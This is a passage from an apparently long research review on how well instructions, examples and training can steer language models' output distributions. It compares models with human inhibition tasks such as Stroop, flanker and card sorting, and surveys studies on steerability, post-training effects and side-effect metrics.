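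How hard a target distribution was to match depended on its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Soft prompts could closely match targets that put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, and targets close to uniform were also relatively easy. The search often failed for targets in between, even with soft prompts. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, Falcon 7B, two Llama models, and models with random, untrained weights, so pre-training can't be the cause.

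Target distributions with moderate entropy were easier to produce when one or a few tokens were far more probable than the rest, or when the target had come from a language model. So among distributions with the same entropy, a model can more easily produce the ones that resemble its normal output.

The structure of the final layer probably explains this. The smallest version of GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits from a vector of only 768 numbers, so it cannot set each logit independently, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. Putting one token far ahead requires getting one relationship right, and a nearly uniform distribution requires only that all the logits be small. But a random target of medium entropy specifies thousands of unrelated differences between logits. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that GPT-2 often couldn't give the two highest probabilities to words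 with different meanings when the context called for both.

This limit is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o failed to produce a 70/30 split when instructed to. That split has an entropy of 0.61 nats, well within the range where soft prompts came close to their targets in the models tested. Some other input would probably produce it.

#### Tokens that can never come first

The same geometry can prevent a token from ever being the top choice. In most models, the final layer stores one vector for each token. It computes the token's logit by multiplying that vector with the model's internal vector, number by number, and adding the results. In a two-dimensional example, four tokens have the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fifth has (0.2, 0.1). The fifth vector is a weighted average of the other four, with weights of 33%, 27%, 22% and 18%. Its logit is therefore always the same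 weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

Neither prompting nor steering the internal vectors can make the fifth token the greedy choice. Sampling can still produce it, but always with a probability below one half. The same is true of any token whose vector lies inside the shape formed by the other tokens' vectors.

In two dimensions, a token's vector can easily fall inside the shape formed by the others, but real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the vocabulary would have to be astronomically large before this happened. Trained vectors aren't random, so exceptions are possible, most plausibly among tokens that are very rare in training. But this geometry is a poor explanation for a model's failure to write an ordinary word, because the model can rank that word first in many other contexts. Searches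 also found prompts that moved some of Falcon's lowest-ranked tokens to the top, which is further evidence against the geometric explanation.

### From a prompt that works to an instruction that works

An output is reachable if some input makes the model produce it. A ten-token string that produces a given word may mean nothing to a reader, and finding it took a search with access to the model's weights. Bhargava and colleagues' 97% figure is therefore good evidence of what a determined attacker could get from these models, but weak evidence of how they respond when someone simply asks for the same word.

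The Bayesian account, by contrast, gives the amount of evidence an override needs but doesn't identify which words carry that evidence. In the coin-flip experiments, the sentence stating the coin's bias contained more information than three sample flips, and a reader who believed it would have needed no flips. But the base models responded to the flips and hardly to the sentence. In pre-training text, a run of similar results is usually followed by more of the same, while a general statement about a coin may be a much less reliable guide to the next word.

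Even plain instructions that mean the same thing can have widely different effects. When Farajidizaji and Raina reworded their request for the wrong sentiment on financial news, the model could produce the wrong answers throughout, but whether it did depended on the wording.

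## How people override habitual responses, and whether the comparison is fair

Psychologists have spent about ninety years testing how well people follow instructions that go against habit, and people are good at some kinds of override and poor at others. A person who understands an instruction can usually follow it however it is phrased, which suggests that models' sensitivity to wording is a defect of machines, but studies that compare people with models often give the two groups rather different tests.

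### What people can suppress

Theories of self-control distinguish habitual responses, which are shaped by frequency and practice, from controlled ones, which take account of the task and replace the habit when it doesn't suit the task. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes some of the best evidence for this distinction, which comes from people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They tend to fall back on what they do most often and neglect spoken instructions. Some patients who had to find their way to a new destination ended up at a familiar one. Psychologists use the term "inhibition" for holding back a habitual response, and it is the nearest human equivalent of an instruction outweighing a language model's prior.

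The standard test of inhibition is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. If the word "blue" is printed in red ink, the right answer is "red". Adults have had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours, so the wrong answer comes to mind first. In J. Ridley Stroop's original 1935 experiment, people took about 74% longer to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting words than to name the colours of 100 squares. People still make few mistakes. In the records of 521 people that Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use in *CogBattery*, accuracy was 97.6% when word and colour matched and 92.5% when they conflicted.

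In the Hayling test, people hear a sentence with its last word missing, such as "She unlocked the door with her", and must finish it with a word that makes no sense there. "Pigeon" would be a good answer, while "key" or "hand" would be a mistake. Like the request to name the capital of France without saying "Paris", the instruction rules out the default answer without supplying a replacement. Healthy adults can do this, but they take longer than when they finish the sentence normally, and they occasionally say a related word. Burgess and Shallice, who introduced the test in the 1990s, found that many people prepared an answer in advance, for example by looking around the room and naming an object. These people do well partly because their answer doesn't depend on the sentence.

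People are much worse at producing random sequences. In a random sequence of digits, about one digit in ten repeats the one before it, but people repeat digits far less often. They also count up or down too often, and their sequences become less random when they have to speak faster. People also favor some digits when they pick only one. When Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 people in the 1970s for the first digit that came to mind, 28% said 7.

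That is still far less lopsided than GPT-4o, which chose 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 10. But the 28% comes from 558 people who answered once each, and much of the spread comes from differences between them. GPT-4o's figure comes from one system that answered 200 times with no memory of its earlier answers. Nobody can test a person that way, so we can't tell from these figures whether one person's choices would vary more than the model's.

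### Conflicting letters and colours

The flanker task, another classic test of inhibition, is easy to put into text. A person sees a row of letters and responds only to the middle one, pressing one key for C or X and another for B or V. The outer letters are assigned to the same key as the middle one in "X X C X X", but to the other key in "B B C B B". People get 93% to 96% of the conflicting rows right.

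*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on a text version, varying the wording and layout of the prompts. The models did well on matching rows but got about 40% to 60% of the conflicting ones right. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 94% on matching rows and 47% on conflicting ones. The conflict also lowered the probability that models gave to correct answers, much as familiar meanings narrowed the margin in favor of correct answers in Wang's Stroop-style test of redefined words.

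These scores do not fully distinguish a strong habit from a missing skill. A model can get every matching row right by reading any letter in it, so a score of 94% doesn't show that the model can find the middle letter. If it can't, it will read an outer letter on many conflicting rows and choose the wrong response with no habit involved. A fairer baseline would surround the target with letters that aren't assigned a response.

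Hou and colleagues ran text versions of both tasks on 54 open models with up to 141 billion parameters. In their Stroop task, a written label replaces the ink colour. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5% when the label and the word conflicted, a drop about seven times as large as in people. On conflicting items, models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, which accounts for 84% of their errors. General confusion would have produced a wider variety of wrong colours, so this pattern is better evidence that the instruction failed to suppress a response.

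The gap between people and models looks larger in percentages than in log odds because people start so close to a perfect score. Conflict lowered the log odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 nats in people and 2.3 nats in the models, roughly twice as much. This comparison is rough because it averages over 54 very different models. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 in people, and the difference was within the margin of error. Conflict affected only three of those nine models more than it affected people.

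The flanker results are less favourable to the models. Only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance on the matching rows. Among those 18, conflict lowered accuracy by about 38 points, compared with 6 in people. Averaged over all 54, the drop was not reliably larger than in people, but the other 36 models had little accuracy to lose.

#### Longer lists

Larger commercial models also have trouble overriding the habit repeatedly. *AI fails classic attention test*, a 2026 PNAS Nexus news release, describes a study in which Suketu Patel and colleagues showed models images of colour words printed in conflicting colours. GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of 5 words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results, whereas people remain accurate on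 long lists.

A model could also do badly on a long list because it loses its place, but the lists that mixed matching and conflicting words suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy on the conflicting words in these lists fell to nearly zero, as would be expected if the model read the words instead of naming their colours. A model that had only lost its place would sometimes have named the right colour by luck.

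Patel and colleagues conclude that model attention has fundamental limitations compared with biological attention. In an earlier conference abstract, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), they argued that transformers lack an explicit mechanism for executive control, the ability to resolve conflicts between competing stimuli. The results show that these models failed at this length, but they don't show that the architecture cannot do better. All the models named in the release are from 2025 or earlier.

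### When the rule keeps changing

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number. They are not told which rule applies, only whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning. Someone who keeps using the old rule after a change makes a perseverative error, so the test appears to measure directly how well people abandon a habit they have just formed.

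De Langis and colleagues ran a text version of the test with three prompts, two of which included advice on strategy. The table shows the results for the largest model in each family, using the prompt that worked best for that model.

| | Correct | Errors from the old rule | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 77% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 4% | 47% |
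| Gemma 2 27B | 41% | 5% | 54% |

The models did much worse than people overall but made fewer of the errors that come from following the old rule. They often failed to work out a rule, or lost it after a few cards, so they had no settled habit to abandon. The low scores are therefore evidence of poor learning from feedback, but they are weak evidence about inhibition.

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports a different conclusion about the same test. Showing models pictures of the cards is unlikely to explain the disagreement alone, because De Langis and colleagues also tested two models that could see the cards, and these were right only 34% to 41% of the time.

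### Learning facts that clash with expectations

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and models the same facts and found that the models depended more on prior expectations. The facts ranked five famous Americans by invented chess ability. In one condition, Einstein ranked above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and in the other he ranked below. Participants learned only about neighbours in the ranking, from true-or-false statements such as "Lincoln is better than Presley", and then answered questions about every pair.

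The researchers fine-tuned three open models of about 70 billion parameters on the statements for 75 passes, so this part of the study concerns training, not an override at inference time. The models learned every statement perfectly, but their accuracy was no better than chance when the same fact appeared in reverse (for example, when "Presley is worse than Lincoln" became a claim about Lincoln).

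| | Einstein above Presley | Presley above Einstein | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 85.8% | 4.6 points |
| Fine-tuned models | 78.5% | 72.8% | 5.8 points |

People were clearly better than the models at drawing conclusions from what they had learned. The evidence that expectations influenced people less is much weaker. The unexpected ranking lowered accuracy by a similar amount in people and models, but the drop was statistically significant only in the models. With 54 people in the analysis, the margin of error on the human drop is about 8 points, so the true effect could easily be larger in people than in the models.

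The analysis may also have removed some of the people who struggled most with the unexpected ranking. Han and McClelland excluded anyone who had not learned the statements to 80% accuracy, which kept 81% of participants given the expected ranking and 69% of those given the unexpected one. That gap could be chance, but if it isn't, the people left in the unexpected group were selected for coping well with the conflict.

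A second experiment bears more directly on overriding a prior, because the researchers put the statements in the prompt without changing the models' weights. This time the models learned faster than people, exceeding 90% accuracy within two rounds of the statements, while people needed about ten. But the unexpected ranking still made the models worse at comparing figures two or three places apart. Han and McClelland acknowledge that people may have had the same problem to a degree too small for a study of this size to detect.

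More than half of the people said they had worked out the full ranking while learning, without being told to. Those who relied on a ranking scored close to 100%. The models could match them when the prompt supplied a similar ranking, but did not construct one themselves. People seem to have done better because they reorganised the information into a form that is easy to consult, which is a different skill from suppressing existing beliefs about Einstein.

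### Analogies in an altered alphabet

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward by one. Now suppose e and m swap places in the alphabet. The letter after d is now m, so "a b c d" changes to "a b c m". The letter after l is now e, so "i j k l" should change to "i j k e". Someone who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will still answer "i j k m".

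Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave problems of this kind to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the altered alphabet printed in the prompt. People's accuracy stayed high, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models' earlier success depended on similarity to their training data. They also checked whether the models understood the change by asking them to name the next letter in an altered alphabet.

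Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had earlier reported that GPT models could solve analogies, replied the same year in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They argued that the altered problems require a form of counting, because a model must track each letter's position in a long list, and that models are bad at counting for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as the human participants did.

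The reply shows that GPT-4 could identify the relation between the strings and apply it to a new order of letters, since it had to put both into the program. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could carry out the rule unaided. Lewis and Mitchell's check also doesn't rule out the counting explanation, because a model that can find one letter's successor may still lose track when it has to compare several letters before answering. As with base 9 arithmetic, the wrong answers could help settle this, since frequent answers like "i j k m" would suggest that the model was using the familiar alphabet.

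### When people follow their beliefs

The tasks so far mostly favour people, but human reasoning also depends heavily on what people already think is true. For example, the argument "all trains are vehicles, and some vehicles are late, so some trains are late" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow, because the late vehicles might all be buses. Replacing "late" with "bicycles" gives an argument of the same form that hardly anyone would accept. In a 1983 study by Evans and colleagues, people asked to judge only whether arguments were logically valid accepted about 90% of the invalid ones with believable conclusions.

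In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research and tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, for the same bias. They wrote new problems in case the published ones were in its training data, and varied the content while keeping the logic fixed. The conclusions agreed with common knowledge, contradicted it, or used invented words. Without worked examples, Chinchilla strongly tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable and invalid if it wasn't. It also tended to call arguments valid when their conclusions used invented words.

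People and Chinchilla also both did better on the Wason selection task when the rule was realistic than when it was arbitrary. In an arbitrary version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7. Even academic mathematicians get this version right less than half the time. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

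People and models may share a pattern of errors for different reasons. Chinchilla scored at or below chance on simple comparisons such as "if puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are smaller than puddles" whenever the content was unfamiliar or false, though Dasgupta and colleagues expected adults to do well on them. It had little grasp of the logic, so its beliefs had more influence, as we would expect if prior beliefs affect answers more when a skill is only half learned. People fail on harder problems. The comparison is good evidence that an instruction to judge only the logic doesn't reliably override belief in people, but weaker evidence that people and models fail for the same reason.

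### Instructions and practice

People in experiments usually get an explanation, some practice and a reason to try. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) examines a case in which models had been compared with people without getting the same help, which made the result misleading. The task was to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Here "holds" has to be singular to agree with "man", although the nearest noun, "cabinets", and the main subject, "keys", are both plural. Earlier research had found that models did worse than people, and worse than chance, on the hardest of these sentences.

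The people in that research had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer, while the models had seen only the beginning of each sentence. Lampinen therefore placed a few correct sentences before each question, using different words from the test. With two simple examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight, its error rate was below 10% in every condition. A model one tenth the size also did better than people when given the same examples.

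His reanalysis of the human data suggests that people were close to chance when they first saw the hardest sentences, even after the practice trials, so their reported ability partly reflected learning during the experiment. The comparison was still imperfect because the people read Italian and looked for grammatical mistakes, while the models read English and chose between two verbs. A few examples also helped the models more than plain instructions did, shifting their output distribution further, as with the coin flips.

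Lampinen's argument is relevant to two of the other comparisons, the altered alphabets and Chinchilla's judgements of arguments, where the models had no practice. It explains little about card sorting, where the models received examples of each rule and explicit advice on strategy but still did much worse than people. Han and McClelland gave people and models the same statements.

Even when people and models get matching instructions, other differences remain, and some of them help the models. A person hears a digit once and has to remember it, while a model can consult everything in its context. A person in a Stroop experiment also works under time pressure. Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions of their tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the change of format. People might well find it easier to report a written colour label than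 an ink colour.

### What the contrast depends on

The claim that people are flexible where models are not depends on people being able to set a habit aside when told to. They can when the task needs only a single response and they have time to produce it, as in the Stroop and Hayling tests. Under time pressure they slip more often. In another test that Hou and colleagues used, people had to press a key when they saw one colour and hold back when they saw any other. They pressed on 21% of the trials where they should have held back, while none of the nine largest models made that mistake in an untimed text version. People's performance on random sequences and believable arguments is even weaker evidence that they can override defaults in general.

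It also assumes that models cannot do the same. The small models in these studies often failed, but size made a large difference on the Stroop task, and the largest Qwen3.5 model that Farajidizaji and Raina tested gave wrong answers on request nearly every time, except in arithmetic. The best evidence that larger models also struggle to override habits comes from the long Stroop lists, because accuracy was high on short lists and the errors followed the habit. Getting through a long list is also similar to the practical problem of keeping bullet points out of a long reply.

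A third assumption is that the difference reflects a missing capacity for control. Human control takes effort, and people adjust how much effort they make. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one sign of this adjustment: people do better on a conflicting item if the previous item also conflicted. If models can make up the difference by doing more computation, they may be missing effort rather than a mechanism that only brains have. *Measuring Cognitive Control Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 108 models on three conflict tasks and found that their performance resembled that of people with limited computational resources.

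The most direct test of this idea comes from the flanker task, which de Langis and colleagues repeated with reasoning versions of two models.

| Model | Matching rows | Conflicting rows |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 47.1% |
| Same size, trained to reason | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen 32B, without reasoning | 91.7% | 63.8% |
| Qwen 32B, with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% |

With reasoning, one model came close to the human range on conflicting rows and the other exceeded it. The models must therefore have had some way to find the middle letter and act on it, though they rarely did so when they had to answer at once.

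The models' reasoning only partly resembles human effort. People need extra time for conflicting rows, but the models wrote equally long reasoning for conflicting and non-conflicting rows. They used at least several hundred tokens for a choice that takes a person less than half a second. However, o1 used more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely, so some models may adjust their effort to difficulty more as people do. More reasoning also doesn't guarantee better control. On the card-sorting test, the reasoning models often failed to finish within 30,000 tokens, and one of them, after feedback that its choice was correct, began generating reasoning about whether the rule had changed.

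Running a program takes a model further from the way people do these tasks. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test*, the researchers who tested models on long lists note that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can write and run code that does the task flawlessly. TechRadar calls this a way around the model's inadequacies, which is accurate as a description of the model's attention. But people who look around the room for a word in the Hayling test also avoid the conflict, and psychologists still count their answers as correct. A comparison of flexibility in following instructions should give a model's workaround the same credit, if people may use equivalent tools.

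## What controllability consists of, and which means provide it

Whether a workaround counts as control depends on which of four properties the user needs: reach, reliability, precision and freedom from side effects. Suppose a housing office asks a model to make a notice to tenants slightly easier to read. Reach is whether at least one permitted input would make the model write a suitable notice. Reliability is how often the request succeeds across repeated attempts and equivalent wordings. Precision is how closely the result matches the degree of change requested. A notice written for six-year-olds would be much simpler than the office asked for. Freedom from side effects means that everything else stays the same, including the length, the tone and the reply deadline.

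A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Bhargava and colleagues found prompts that elicited some very unlikely words, but no user would think of typing those prompts. GPT-4o reliably switched its answer when the target changed from 70% A to 70% B, but it missed the requested proportion completely. Cutting off Qwen3 32B's reasoning helped with altered mathematics problems but more than halved its accuracy on the originals.

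### Following instructions and being steerable

Tests of instruction following usually check whether an output meets a stated requirement. Steerability is how far and how accurately the output changes as the request varies over a range of goals. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* that people often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. A benchmark built from real chats could therefore give a high score to a model that handles only the common combination.

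The information that steers a model doesn't have to be an instruction. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) define in-context steerability as the ability to change output probabilities in response to new information in the prompt. For example, a user might paste in ten of their own emails so that the model writes an eleventh in their style, which it can't have learned in training.

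They contrast this with capability elicitation, in which examples prompt the model to use something it already knows. A few solved translations may show a base model that it should translate, but they don't change the correct translation of the next sentence. Both count as in-context learning, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. By this definition, the flipped-label experiments tested steerability, because only the examples could show that "negative" now meant favourable.

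### How post-training changes steerability

Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks that require steering, such as predicting a particular person's next survey answer from their earlier ones. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, and gave the tuned models the best of three prompt formats. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

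The table shows two of the steering tasks for Gemma 3 12B. In the number game, the model predicts a person's yes-or-no judgements about which numbers belong together. The loss is measured on the person's real answers, and calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The last column shows results for a version of the model trained with the researchers' own method.

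| Task and measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values survey, accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Values survey, loss (nats) | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| Values survey, calibration error | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Number game, accuracy | 64.3% | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| Number game, loss (nats) | 0.71 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| Number game, calibration error | 0.029 | 0.163 | 0.015 |

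On these tasks, instruction tuning made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top answer was right. In the number game, the tuned model's loss was 1.80 nats, much worse than the 0.69 it would have got by giving "yes" and "no" 50% each, even though its accuracy was slightly higher than the base model's. The 35 drops in accuracy show that tuning also changed which answer came first. A higher temperature could correct much of the overconfidence, but it can't reverse those changes because it doesn't affect the order of the answers.

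Sorensen and colleagues offer several possible causes, including strong priors that examples can't outweigh and too much training on tasks with a single right answer. They did not test these explanations.

#### Training on spreads of answers

The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on sequences of a task description followed by many outputs from the same source, in random order. The outputs can be one survey respondent's answers, poems in a given form, or draws from a random distribution. Only the outputs contribute to the loss. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it does best by updating on the earlier ones.

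The ordinary training loss is enough to reward a model for giving probabilities that match how often each output occurs. If 70% of the outputs are A and 30% are B, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39 nats, because each B adds a large loss.

The gains over the base models were modest when the prompt contained examples. Loss on multiple-choice tasks fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, but accuracy improved in only 3 and fell in 2. The method helped much more when the prompt contained only a description. Over 22 tasks whose outputs a program could check, Gemma with the method produced an average of 40.5 different valid outputs in 100 attempts, while the base and instruction-tuned versions each averaged no more than 6.2. The base model mostly produced invalid outputs, and the instruction-tuned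 model kept repeating itself.

Sorensen and colleagues also measured how far the models' probabilities were from known distributions, such as poll results. Instruction tuning made the match worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, often several times worse. The exception was Llama's draws from an urn, although they write that the match got worse on every task. Spectrum Tuning improved on the base model in 10 comparisons and did worse in one.

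The resulting models are weaker assistants. They scored about the same as base models on general benchmarks, below the instruction-tuned versions, and often ignored explicit limits such as "in five words". The training therefore improved control over the spread of answers without providing the precision that ordinary post-training gives. Models trained from the instruction-tuned weights matched the target distributions almost equally well as those trained from the base weights, so a fairly short round of further training can reverse whatever instruction tuning does to this ability.

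### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Commercial post-training combines so many aims that comparing base and tuned models can't show which aim reduced steerability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, therefore trained each copy of a model towards only one end of one cultural scale, such as collectivism to individualism, and tested it during training. They did this for both ends of six scales. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, one for each end of the scale.

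They distinguish two effects. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. Steerability loss means that the model becomes less able to adopt another perspective when the prompt explicitly asks for it. A model could show default collapse without steerability loss. For example, a model that recommends meat recipes by default could still switch when the user mentions being vegan.

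To measure the default, the researchers counted how often the model chose the trained side on new questions with a neutral prompt. To measure steerability, they stated each side in turn as a principle and told the model to answer by it, even if this conflicted with what it would otherwise recommend. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions, so a model that always gave the trained answer would score zero.

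Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning led the models to choose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. Steerability started high and declined as training continued. RLHF produced the same two effects in Llama 3.1, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, produced them in GPT-4.1 mini. For the same number of training steps, weakening the penalty for departing from the starting model reduced steerability further. Both effects extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

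The training rewarded answers to neutral questions, yet it also changed the answers to prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite view. The formula that relates reward to log odds doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A network shares its weights across all prompts, so behavior learned from one kind of prompt can spread to others.

#### Unable or unwilling?

Dierking and colleagues then asked whether the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, or could tell but didn't give it. They showed a model the same two answers with a description of one side and asked which answer expressed that side. Recognition fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and steering rarely succeeded where recognition failed. They conclude that most of the loss came with a failure to recognise the right answer, and only a small part with refusal.

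They also fine-tuned the final versions of Llama 3.1 on recognition questions alone. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a small number of updates, and the models mostly kept their trained default.

The recognition test may not separate inability from habit, though. It presents the same pair of answers as the training did, and the training rewarded choosing one side whenever such a pair appeared. A model that kept choosing that side would fail the test even if it understood the other side as well as before. Consistent with this explanation, some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. The quick recovery also suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. Dierking and colleagues warn that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike,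 so training on one might have directly improved performance on the other.

The experiment shows that a model can have both a strong default and good steerability. It is weaker evidence about how much steerability commercial models have lost, because their developers don't train them so single-mindedly towards one side.

#### Setting the default mix

Developers can also try to prevent the collapse. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective that keeps the mix of perspectives close to a target chosen by the developer. In the ideal solution, the share of each perspective is

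share ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(1−w) × (target share)^w,

where w runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary training would produce one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split. With w at 0.5, the odds of 99 to 1 shrink to their square root, about 10 to 1, so the minority view appears 9% of the time. With w at 0.9 it appears 39% of the time. In a preliminary test on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the method brought the mix closer to its target while still increasing the reward on a different cultural scale. It changes what a model says by default, and the researchers leave open whether it also preserves steerability.

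#### Do reasoning models stay more steerable?

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) reports a small result that suggests some kinds of post-training do less harm than others. OLMo 3, like OLMo-2, has public versions from each training stage, but also has separate branches trained for chat and safety and for reasoning. For each version, Clark trained an adapter that can push the model towards or away from honesty, then measured whether the pushes changed its answers to moral dilemmas in the intended direction. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises changes in the wrong direction and changes on unrelated questions. The final reasoning model scored 6.4 and the final chat model 0.3.

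This is very weak evidence that reasoning training preserves controllability. Clark calls the effects small, and scores elsewhere in the paper typically vary by 5 to 7 points between random starts of the same experiment, about as much as the two models differ. The reasoning branch also fell to 1.2 at an intermediate stage. The test covers only one intervention inside the network, so it gives little evidence of how the models respond to prompts. The base model scored 0.0, but base models were more steerable in Sorensen and colleagues' tests, so the two studies are measuring different abilities.

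### Measuring side effects

Chang and colleagues examined side effects by having models rewrite texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, using fixed formulas instead of a language model's judgement. Each text is a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request such as "make this slightly harder to read and much longer" corresponds to another point. The steering error is the distance between the requested point and the point for the model's rewrite.

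They split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect score is the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the total movement.

Suppose a text is scored only on reading difficulty and formality, in that order. It starts at (0.3, 0.4), the user wants (0.6, 0.4), and the model produces (0.5, 0.6). The steering error is the distance from the output to the target, √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. The model made two thirds of the requested change in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.33. It also raised formality by 0.2, which the user didn't request. The text moved a total distance of 0.28, so the side-effect score is 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71.

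Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718 over 2,048 requests, so its outputs typically changed about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random outputs. Larger and newer models were better at making the right amount of change, but they had almost as many side effects as smaller ones.

Some side effects followed common associations between qualities of a text. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal. Its error was 0.404 on requests to change difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 on requests to change them in opposite directions. A human editor might well do the same, since difficult writing is usually more formal, but this tendency makes it harder for a user to get a text that is both difficult and casual.

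#### Prompts, repeated attempts and reinforcement learning

Telling Llama 3.1 8B how to make the changes, or asking it to explain its edits first, improved its calibration, but side effects stayed high, even with an instruction to change nothing else. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The model can therefore produce better outputs than it usually does. But each doubling of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031, and the method needs a program to score the results.

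Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B, in a simpler test that covered only reading difficulty and formality. The table gives averages, which are not comparable with the medians above.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Training that penalises only miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
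| Training that penalises only side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Training that penalises the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

After training on the full error, which combines miscalibration and side effects, the model did better in one attempt than the unchanged model did in its best of 128, but side effects rose slightly. The unchanged model's side-effect score is low partly because it copied the text without any changes in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. The two middle rows of training results show that training has to penalise both parts of the error. Penalising only miscalibration more than doubled the side effects, and penalising only side effects made the model much worse at the requested change.

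Chang and colleagues also report that training reduced the gap in side effects, from 0.114 to 0.005, between requests that follow the usual association and requests that go against it. But this was mostly because side effects got worse for requests that follow the association, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. For requests that go against it, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. The smaller gap is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to control the two qualities separately.

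### Making an instruction count for more

A plain instruction is the easiest way to override a learned output distribution. When it fails, a user can add examples, which may eventually outweigh the prior, according to the log-odds equation in *Belief Dynamics*. Someone with access to the logits can also magnify the effect of the instruction already in the prompt.

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, run the model twice at each step. One run has the full prompt and gives the logits L_O. The other leaves out the task description and gives L_W, which shows what the model would do without it. They then choose the next token from

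L = L_O + α (L_O − L_W),

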